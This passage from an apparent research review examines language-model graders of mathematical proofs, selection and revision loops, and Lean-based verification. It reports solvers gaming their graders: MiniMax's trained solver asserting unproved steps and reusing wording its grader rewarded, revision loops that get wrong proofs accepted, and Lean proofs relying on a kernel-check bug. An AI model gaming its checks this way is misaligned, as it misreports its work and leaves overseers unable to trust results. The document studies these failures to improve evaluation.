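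The table compares the panels and adds *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The effective votes for Grayzel and Liu come from the formula above. Grayzel's row covers only flawed proofs, while the other rows cover all items, so the comparison is rough.

| Study | Task | Panel size | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
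| Grayzel | Grading flawed proofs | 3 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Liu | Solving mathematics and science problems | 4 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better of two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | Judging whether one sentence implies another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

### Do graders favour their own proofs?

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to mark its own solutions, or those of models in its family, too generously. The evidence for it in proof grading is mixed. On USAMO 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini overmarked OpenAI's solvers by more than the others. Experts gave OpenAI's o1-pro and Alibaba's QwQ the same total of 1.2 points, so comparing these two allows for the quality of the work. o4-mini gave o1-pro 11.6 points more than the experts did, and QwQ 5.9 more. But o3-mini, also from OpenAI, overmarked QwQ by more than o1-pro, by 22.6 points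 compared with 18.1.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of model graders, citing earlier work. They designed the USAMO 2026 jury to reduce such biases. Their results don't clearly show self-preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored its own proofs 11.3 percentage points too high, but Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 19.1 points too high.

Claude's proofs were worse, so a generous grader had more room to overmark them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. One rough correction is to divide the marks each grader wrongly awarded by the total marks the proofs should have lost.

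| Grader | Solver | Marks lost after human review | Marks the grader gave back | Share given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 25.6 | 11.3 | 44% |
| Gemini | Claude | 53.0 | 19.1 | 36% |
| Claude | Claude | 53.0 | 11.9 | 22% |
| Claude | Gemini | 25.6 | 6.0 | 23% |

By this measure, Claude graded the two sets of proofs alike. Gemini graded its own proofs slightly more generously, but the difference was only about two percentage points of its total score in a six-problem competition. GPT-5.4, the third grader, gave all three solvers, including itself, almost exactly the right scores.

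Grayzel looked for self-preference on ProofBench and also found little. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed fewer of each solver's proofs than the experts did. The gap was 2.8 percentage points for the related model DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. Each solver wrote 145 proofs, so these gaps amount to about four, seven and ten proofs, which is too few to distinguish a preference from chance.

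The evidence is stronger in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own answer to a medical question with how other models ranked the same answer, which holds the quality of the answer fixed. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other models did, and removing the marking scheme did not weaken the effect.

A grader can favour its own proof without recognising the proof as its own. If a model uses a false lemma when it writes a proof, it will probably accept the lemma when it grades the proof. This kind of self-preference is the extreme case of a shared blind spot, because the solver and the grader are the same model. It matters most when the grader is used to choose or train the solver, which the next section covers.

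Belief is only part of the explanation, because models also miss errors in their own work that they have the knowledge to find. Han cites a test of 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after it checked its work, even though the models caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

### Testing the remedies

Using graders from different model families reduces shared errors, but the measured benefit is modest. In Liu's study, the correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models in different families. For a panel of four, these correlations give an effective number of votes of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7, respectively. The difference between families was larger in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

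Kohli found almost no benefit from using judges from different companies. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Grayzel's three proof graders already came from different companies, but that does not guarantee independent errors.

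Hiding the author's identity doesn't seem to help much either. In the medical study, the judges' self-preference fell by about 8% when they were told who wrote each answer, although the researchers had expected it to rise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can influence a judge in either direction, so leaving them out is sensible. But Grayzel's graders received only a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and they still passed the same 45 flawed proofs.

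Rewriting every proof in one style might stop graders from rewarding polished writing. MathArena did this before grading USAMO 2026, and its reviewers checked that the rewriting model, Gemini, followed the instructions. Gemini and Claude still gave some solvers scores that were 6 to 19 percentage points too high. Dekoninck and colleagues don't report a comparison with the original proofs, so the rewriting may have prevented larger errors. It could also introduce bias, since Gemini was both a grader and a contestant. Changing the style would not have exposed the circular proof about $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$, because its flaw was in the argument.

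Planted errors can reveal a blind spot, because the tester knows what is wrong with each proof and can count the flaws that every grader misses. Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues built a pipeline called TROJAN to automate it. A model receives a correct proof, a marking scheme and a target mark, and inserts errors that should bring the proof down to that mark. The same model then criticises and revises the result until the errors match the target in several consecutive reviews.

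Two experts checked 50 of these proofs. The intended marks matched the experts' marks well, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.78, and 83% were within one point. Training graders on the synthetic proofs brought the graders' marks closer to the experts'.

A model that plants errors to test graders can deliberately include only those it recognises as errors. The test therefore leaves out false lemmas that the model would accept and gaps that it always overlooks. Using several models would help only if they missed different errors. In the comparison of Trojan-Bench with ProofBench, graders also behaved very differently on planted and natural errors, so a good result on planted errors is weak evidence of a good result on natural ones.

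Han therefore argues for measuring blind spots on the solver's own mistakes. For proofs, this means collecting flawed proofs by that solver, having experts confirm the flaws, and counting how many of the proofs every grader misses. The sample has to be fairly large. If the whole panel misses none of 100 flawed proofs, its true joint miss rate could still be as high as 3%, nearly four times the 0.8% that three independent graders would have if each missed 20%.

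## What happens when a solver is selected or trained by its grader?

A grader becomes less reliable when its verdicts decide which proofs survive. Developers use graders this way in three settings. In *selection*, the solver writes many proofs and the grader picks one. In *revision*, the solver rewrites a proof until the grader stops objecting. In *training*, developers use the grader's mark as a reward and adjust the solver to earn more of it.

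Selecting or training a solver with a grader removes the flaws that the grader detects and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose a grader passes 5% of flawed proofs, and a solver attempts a problem that it cannot solve. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%$ with 16 attempts and 96% with 64. The grader still passes only 5% of flawed proofs, but a system that returns any passing attempt will usually return a flawed proof for a problem like this.

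Training can do more damage, because it changes what the solver writes. If half of a solver's proofs are sound, about 95% of the proofs this grader accepts are sound. Now suppose training shifts the flawed half towards errors that the grader misses, until the grader accepts 50% of the flawed proofs. Only 67% of the accepted proofs are then sound, and testing the grader on proofs written before the training would not reveal the change.

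### Choosing the best of many proofs

In *best-of-n* selection, the solver writes $n$ proofs and the system returns the one the grader scores highest. If the grader only accepts or rejects, the system must pick at random among the accepted proofs. More attempts raise the chance that some proof is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted proof is sound. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this a precision ceiling and argues that extra attempts can make up for false rejections. They can do so only partly, because false rejections also lower the ceiling, by the precision formula given earlier.

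Even random grading errors can greatly reduce the accuracy of selected answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics questions 32 times each. Selecting answers with a perfect grader gave 77.2% accuracy. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. A grader that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, about the same as not selecting at all.

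In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a grader had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Model judges underestimated that share.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* has the most detailed selection test for proofs. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. ProofGrader, which consists of five o3 runs given a reference solution and marking scheme, picked proofs that averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62. The proofs picked by a version of o3 that only accepted or rejected them averaged 2.48.

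The coarse scale isn't the whole explanation, because o3 also did much worse than ProofGrader when it used the 0–7 scale without either document.

In the same study, o3 compared proofs in pairs, using either all 120 possible pairs or a knockout with 15 matches. ProofGrader beat both methods. Some of the comparison methods also showed signs of getting worse as the number of candidates grew, as we would expect if a larger pool gives the selector more chances to find a proof it overrates.

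ProofGrader's lead of 1.66 points over the yes-or-no grader may overstate its value to someone who needs a correct proof. Only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 points or more, so on the other 15 a better choice could only mean a failed proof with a higher mark. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Selecting proofs by 0-to-7 grades led to higher average marks than selecting them by accept/reject grades, but it did not consistently find more correct proofs.

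Dekoninck and colleagues had found that pairwise tournaments select proofs better than individual grades do, while the ProofGrader study found the opposite. To try to settle this, Mahdavi and colleagues compared a full tournament with the average of 32 grades per proof, on these 29 problems and on 60 others with eight proofs each. Neither method was consistently better. Adding a reference solution or marking scheme didn't help either method, and made Qwen's choices worse. The tests are small: in the set of 29, one problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

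With hundreds of candidates, both methods take a lot of compute, so the team combined them. For Problem 2 of USAMO 2025, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs, a knockout reduced them to 16, and the same model graded each survivor 32 times. This picked a correct proof half the time, while the simpler baseline never did.

A tournament can also select a worse proof over a better one. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by the Chinese company MiniMax that generates, revises and ranks proofs. On Problem 2 of USAMO 2026, the system's pool contained a proof worth 6 points, but one worth 2 won the tournament because the ranking model favored its style. On the other 11 problems in the test, the system picked a proof with the highest mark in its pool.

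Using a stronger model as the final grader doesn't remove the problem. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems, 5 and 6, which GPT-OSS-120B had produced with various selection methods. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. A false acceptance rate of 15% is not unusual, but because none of these proofs was correct, every proof that GPT-5 accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote of five fixed this.

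Majority voting makes a grader even more likely to miss flaws that it already misses more than half the time, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also points out. Selection by the grader tends to leave exactly these flaws in the proofs.

### Revising until the grader agrees

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how a solver can revise a proof to address each of the grader's objections until the grader finds no errors, or only minor ones, even though the proof may be completely wrong. They call this a *cognitive well*. The solver and grader are usually the same model, so they tend to miss the same errors.

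A pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang revises a proof until its grader accepts it five times in a row. Luong and colleagues ran it on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, restarting it up to 100 times per problem, and it returned a solution that its grader had accepted for 28. The benchmark's grader, which had reference solutions, judged most of the 28 completely wrong, and experts gave the pipeline only 24% of the available marks.

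When Dang and colleagues ran the same pipeline once per problem, it accepted solutions to only 15 problems, and the benchmark's grader gave 14 of those solutions full marks. The restarts therefore seem to have added many more wrong solutions than right ones. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because the benchmark's grader can also be too generous.

The one wrong solution from that run contained proofs of two partial results and an explicit note that the last step was missing. The pipeline's grader checked the partial results but not whether they solved the problem. In 20 further checks, it accepted this solution six times. A proof with a 30% chance of acceptance passes five checks in a row only about once in 400 tries, but a pipeline can make many tries by repeatedly revising and rechecking.

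The proposed remedy is to test doubtful claims separately from the proof. When progress stalls, a model selects up to three claims that the proof depends on. Fresh copies of the solver, which don't see the proof, then try to prove each claim and its negation. The system stores whichever they prove and gives it to the next round of solvers. If they prove the negation, the next solvers have a reason to abandon the approach. One solver in each round starts without these results, so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea.

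With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the separate claims, it scored 34.3%, even with a budget as large as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem. An automated grader gave both scores.

The evidence that the surrounding proof misleads the model is weaker. Dang and colleagues had a model try to settle 73 claims, first with each claim on its own and then with the problem and two earlier attempts included. It settled 30 without the extra text and 25 with it. They stress that the model failed on 20 of those 30 when the text was added. But it must also have settled 15 of the 43 claims it had failed on before, so much of the change looks like ordinary variation between runs.

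The pipeline's own grader is designed to be strict. The table compares it with the benchmark's grader, ProofAutoGrader, on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, with 6 points as the pass mark. All three graders ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Same, with three of the pipeline's attempts in view | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
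| ProofAutoGrader, with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The first grader agrees least with the experts' bands, yet it gave better results inside the pipeline than the second. A false rejection there only triggers another round of revision, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. Agreement with experts on a fixed set of solutions is therefore a poor basis for choosing a grader to use in a loop.

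Experts also blindly graded one complete run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro. Dang and colleagues report that the experts' marks were consistent with ProofAutoGrader's, which suggests that the pipeline's proofs did more than satisfy graders. The pipeline's best score, 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from the automated grader alone. On one version of Gemini Deep Think, that grader's score differed from the experts' by about 15 percentage points.

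### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the solver and the grader together

When a grader supplies the reward, training can only favour what the grader checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds a minimal example in which a model must replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the grader checks only the last pair. This grader never rejects a correct answer, but it gives a response with only the last pair right the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward does not encourage the model to work out the other five.

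Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to make the grader harder to satisfy in four steps:

1. **Train a grader.** Experts marked model-written proofs 0 (fatal flaws), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete). The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the experts' mark.
2. **Train a second grader to check the first.** The first grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark and inventing the errors. Experts therefore scored its written analyses, and a second grader learned to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the mark. Its score then became a factor in the first grader's reward.
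3. **Train the solver.** The solver writes a proof and an assessment of it, and gets a reward for both.
4. **Retrain the grader** on the new proofs as the solver improves.

Let $s$ be the grader's mark for the proof, $s'$ the mark the solver gives itself, and $m$ the second grader's score for the solver's assessment. If the response has the right format, the solver's reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

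With $m=1$, the rewards are as follows.

| Grader's mark | Solver's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the solver gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, so it has a reason to look for its own errors. But the formula compares the solver's mark with the grader's, not with the mark the proof deserves. If the grader passes a flawed proof, a solver that calls it perfect gets the full reward.

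The second grader raised the average quality score of the first grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's accuracy in marking proofs stayed the same. The second grader also supplied those quality scores, so part of the gain could come from the first grader learning to write what the second grader scores highly, rather than better analyses.

The team automated the labels used for retraining. The grader analyses each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every analysis that reports an error. If the second grader confirms enough of the harshest analyses, the proof gets their mark. If it confirms no reported error, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds this replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels matched expert judgments well in spot checks. The method fails when every analysis misses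 a flaw, because the proof then gets a 1 and retraining teaches the grader to accept the flaw.

The final system searched for a proof of each competition problem until one passed all 64 checks or the budget ran out, and experts then marked the results. It fully solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO, four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed the 64 checks, and on the others the solver usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is good evidence that the grader still worked after training. However, false acceptances are most likely on problems the system fails to solve completely, and there were only four of these.

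The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is less convincing because DeepSeek's own grader marked those proofs, and only DeepSeek's solver had trained against it.

### MiniMax: rising rewards for flawed proofs

Chen and colleagues describe a training run that used a single grader with a marking scheme. The reward rose, and the training metrics looked good for several hundred steps, but the solver was learning to satisfy the grader. Its proofs became about three times as long, and more than 80% followed the same template. Many asserted the hardest step instead of proving it. The solver also picked up wording that this particular grader rewarded.

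The team gave a second judge 30 proofs from late in the run that had earned a perfect reward. The judge rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. One solution with a perfect reward had guessed the shape in a figure that was missing from the problem.

The second judge appears to be another model, and it also made serious mistakes. One solution included the claim that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written as $(x^2-1)/(y^2-1)$ with $x,y>1$. The judge rejected this with the supposed counterexample $9=(5^2-1)/(2^2-1)$, but the right-hand side is 8. The claim is still false, because $225=(26^2-1)/(2^2-1)$.

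In another case, the judge produced an argument that the coin puzzle in Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO has no solution. A solution does exist, and the first move can change the quantity that the argument treats as constant. Both of the graded solutions had real gaps, so the low marks may still be right. But the judge's argument was bad in two of the four published cases, which makes the figure of 17% very rough. The report gives no human marks for these 30 proofs.

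For its next model, M3, MiniMax built a grader with four layers. Simple rules first remove empty or malformed proofs. A model then strips out standard phrases and headings. Three judges mark what is left, two with a marking scheme and one without, and the reward is the lowest of their marks. Chen and colleagues accept more false rejections in exchange for fewer false acceptances, because the solver learns to repeat what was wrongly accepted, while a false rejection usually affects only one proof.

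There is little direct evidence for that argument, though it is plausible. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared two graders as sources of reward for training a model on coding tasks. The one that accepted more wrong programs was worse, even though it rejected slightly fewer correct ones. The paper draws no conclusion about whether false acceptances are inherently more harmful than false rejections, because it had only one run per grader.

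Experts reviewed M3's final proofs for the 2025 IMO and USAMO 2026 and agreed that all nine proofs that had received full marks were complete and correct. Finding no errors in nine proofs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%. They also found that M3 often relied on long case-by-case arguments, which the team attributes to the strict reward. Since the new model differs from the old one in many ways, the results don't show which layer of the grader helped, if any.

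### Held-out graders, human audits and retraining

A *held-out grader* is one that plays no part in selection or training. It takes little enough compute to run throughout training, and if the reward rises while the held-out marks stay flat, that is a clear warning that the solver may be exploiting its training grader. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small solver with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader and measured progress on two separate benchmarks. The reward and the benchmark scores rose together, so even a modest grader can supply a useful reward.

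A held-out grader does not reveal errors caused by a blind spot it shares with the training grader. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system entered in the 2026 IMO. The system's search accepted a proof only if all 16 of its grader's judgments gave it full marks. By the end of the contest, the internal grader and a separate jury of models both put the system at about 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave it 30, so the jury had missed the internal grader's small overestimate. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where each proof earned one point.

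The internal grader was still useful for ranking. After the deadline, the search found a new proof for Problem 6 that the grader scored higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, though without the official marking scheme.

A held-out grader also loses its independence if developers use it to choose which version of a solver to keep, because that choice is another round of best-of-n selection.

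Developers can test a grader before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two texts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this for graders of written explanations, on a task where software can compute the true quality. One grader preferred the worse text 20.8% of the time because it could not detect padding. In training, it gave almost perfect rewards, but the true quality diverged from them. The test can only find weaknesses that its examples expose, and a solver may later exploit others.

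The most direct check is for experts to read proofs the grader has recently accepted. A random sample of all proofs would include some the grader already rejects, and an audit from early in training goes out of date as the solver changes. If experts find no error in 60 accepted proofs, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such proofs are flawed. Experts can read that many proofs a few times during a training run, but not after every step.

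Retraining lets the grader adapt to the solver's new mistakes, but it needs correct labels, and the grader may learn the wrong thing. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small grader on expert verdicts, and its precision on a separate set of proofs rose from 23% to 54%. On a set of solutions to final-answer problems, half of them with the right answer, its precision rose only from 60% to 63%, and it accepted far fewer of the solutions with right answers. The researchers suspect it had mainly learned to notice missing justifications rather than to follow the mathematics better.

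Kong and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding their grader for analyses that match the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. When a proof had to be accepted in all eight grading passes, the grader outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs held out from training. Those proofs did not come from a solver trained against the grader, so the result doesn't show how reliable the grader would be if it were used to reward a solver.

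## What can symbolic tools and proof assistants check?

Symbolic tools and proof assistants replace part of a grader's judgment with calculation. A computer algebra system can show that two expressions are equal, an ordinary program can check a calculation or a counterexample, and a proof assistant can check an entire proof. These tools rarely make mistakes in what they check. Most of the remaining risk is that a person or model will make a mistake when translating the prose into a form the tool can read.

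### Comparing expressions

SymPy, a free computer algebra system, can verify that 0.5 equals 1/2 and that $2\sqrt2$ equals $\sqrt8$. A program that compares answers character by character would mark these pairs as different. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that accepting symbolically equal answers raised one small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by about 18 percentage points.

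MathArena's first answer checker used SymPy. Dekoninck and colleagues report that it became brittle and needed more and more manual intervention as the questions got harder. One likely reason is that many answers aren't single formulas. "All even $k$" and "$k=2m$ for some positive integer $m$" are the same answer to Problem 5 of USAMO 2025, but a parser can match them only if somebody has programmed it to handle both wordings.

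The team tested the language model that replaced this parser in August 2026 on all earlier editions of ArXivMath, MathArena's set of research-level questions with definite answers. The 99.65% agreement mentioned earlier comes from that test and means the model was wrong on about one response in 290. Its error rate may be somewhat higher on the harder questions that MathArena has used since August. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using a language model in place of rigid symbolic comparison. Comparing final answers is much easier than grading a proof, because the model is given the correct answer and doesn't need to follow an argument.

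### Calculations and counterexamples

A program can settle a claim about particular numbers. For example, one line of code would have shown that the counterexample from MiniMax's second judge was false. Successful cases can't prove a general claim, however many there are, though one correct counterexample disproves it.

Numerical searches can find counterexamples that another tool then confirms. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. The team tried it on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, which asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The system solved a version with real-valued functions, but Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the complex-valued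 version. Computers round numbers in such searches, so the difference it found could have been a rounding error. The team therefore stated the counterexample in Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it correct.

Some benchmarks of open problems check solutions by computation alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that this works only when the solution is an object a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. The HorizonMath benchmark accepts some formulas because they match a numerical value to high precision, but its creators describe those formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

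### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its users state theorems in a formal language, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large library that the Lean community maintains. Lean represents a theorem as a *type* and a proof as a *term* of that type (*AIProver*, 2026).

In programming, a type describes a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. In Lean, the type for "A implies B" describes functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. The type for "some $x$ has property P" describes pairs containing a particular $x$ and a proof that it has property P. A proof is therefore a piece of data, and Lean checks it by confirming that it has the right type.

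Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem some_reciprocal_is_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The first line states that some real number $x$ satisfies $1/x=0$. The second line is the proof, which pairs the number 0 with a Mathlib theorem that $1/0=0$.

For long proofs, people usually write *tactics*, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify", and Lean builds the proof term from them. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished term. A user has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the language model that chose them.

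In ordinary mathematics, the theorem above is false, because $1/x$ is never zero. Lean accepts it because division in Mathlib must return a value for every input, and it returns 0 when the divisor is 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions, such as setting the real square root of −1 to 0 and $2-3$ to 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. The theorem is true of Mathlib's division, which differs from ordinary division only when the divisor is 0, where ordinary division is undefined.

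### Making sure the kernel checked it

A Lean file can look complete without containing a proof. It may include `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any unfinished goal, or declare the theorem itself as an axiom. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one tactic report success on theorems that the kernel had not checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three purported proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

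Lean's developers maintain a checker called Comparator to prevent this. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted proof, and compiles them separately. The proof passes only if it proves exactly the same statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a user must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission.

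### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Comparator needs a statement to compare with, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the original problem. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements."

Wrong statements are common even in published benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals count some problems several times because the versions overlap, and more than half of the 398 came from one benchmark.

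A faulty statement can make a solver look worse or better than it is. Two Lean provers solved none of 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove. With corrected statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The opposite happened when an AI system called Aristotle solved a Lean version of Problem 124 in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

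The convention about division by zero also causes less obvious mismatches. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a textbook exercise, in which a nonempty set of real $n\times n$ matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean translation reads almost the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition without containing the identity, so the translated statement is false. One of three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10.

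### How often are translations faithful?

*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. The proof assistant Lean can check whether a translation *compiles*, meaning that its syntax is valid and its types fit together, but a person or another model still has to judge whether it has the same meaning as the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times. For the two newest translators in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

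| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with search and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Giving the GPT-5.2 agent Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that the judges rejected. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. In one case, a condition meant to restrict every loop in a region became one that didn't mention the loop and was always true.

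The newest models' real success rates are probably higher than 83%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the newest models' 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and they blamed the translation in only four cases. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 or faults in the textbook statements. However, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

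Research-level statements are much harder to translate. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tested translations of 178 statements, from postgraduate to research level. It pairs each statement with a set of simpler formal statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. A translation passes if Lean can confirm that it implies all of them and follows from them together. A specialised agent using Claude Opus 4.8 produced translations of which 61.8% compiled, but only 11.2% passed. Opus 4.8 is older than the best models in the table, so the harder material may not explain the whole difference.

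Several further checks can catch unfaithful statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) removes the comments from the Lean statement, then has one model translate it back into English and another compare the translation with the original. A numerical test also checks the formal statement, and a *vacuity* check looks for proofs that succeed only because the assumptions can never all hold. When Tsoukalas and colleagues translated 492 conjectures about integer sequences, their system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms. This guards against a wrong definition, but the conjecture itself could still be mistranslated, so people also reviewed the statements.

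Translating an entire proof is harder still, but it is now possible for some research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that received two papers on Erdős problems and a separate file with seven theorems to prove. The system proved all seven in Lean, in about 27,000 lines of code with 258 lemmas and theorems. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result has to read the seven statements and the definitions they use, but not the rest of the code.

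A formal proof that Lean accepts shows that the theorem is true, but a grader also needs to know whether the written proof is correct. The formal proof may use a different argument or fill a gap that the solver left. *AIProver* therefore separately requires the formal proof to follow the original argument, and a judge has to check this because Lean can't.

### When the translation fails

A written proof may be correct even if no Lean proof is found. *Magenta* (2026) notes that Lean can reject an attempt because the mathematics is wrong or because the model has translated a correct argument badly. Its system uses another model to decide which has happened, then either repairs the Lean code or returns to the mathematics. The search for a Lean proof may also fail because the proof depends on a standard theorem that Mathlib lacks, or because time runs out.

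*LeanSide*, the step checker that wrongly faulted some correct proofs, shows students how it interpreted each step. It splits the student's text into small claims, translates each into Lean, and then translates the Lean back into ordinary language, which it displays beside the original step. The student can then see whether the system rejected the step they wrote or a mistranslation of it. The developers also try to keep the translating model from fixing a flawed argument, since the student would then get approval for a proof they hadn't written.

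A formal proof that a claim is false is much better evidence. If the Lean statement accurately expresses the claim made in a step, and Lean accepts a proof of that statement's negation, the step is wrong.

### Solvers that write in Lean

Researchers can avoid translating a solver's argument into Lean by asking the solver for a Lean proof. MathArena does this in ArXivLean, which takes new results from recent papers. Solvers receive each result in prose and as a Lean statement that an experienced Lean user has checked against the paper. They return a Lean proof, and Comparator accepts or rejects it.

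On the 53 questions in the September 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 17.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on that month's ArXivMath, where it only had to give final answers. The two sets of questions are different, so the gap doesn't show how many correct arguments GPT-6.1 Sol failed to write in Lean. The reviewer kept only results whose proofs seemed reasonable to formalise. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score close to zero without that selection.

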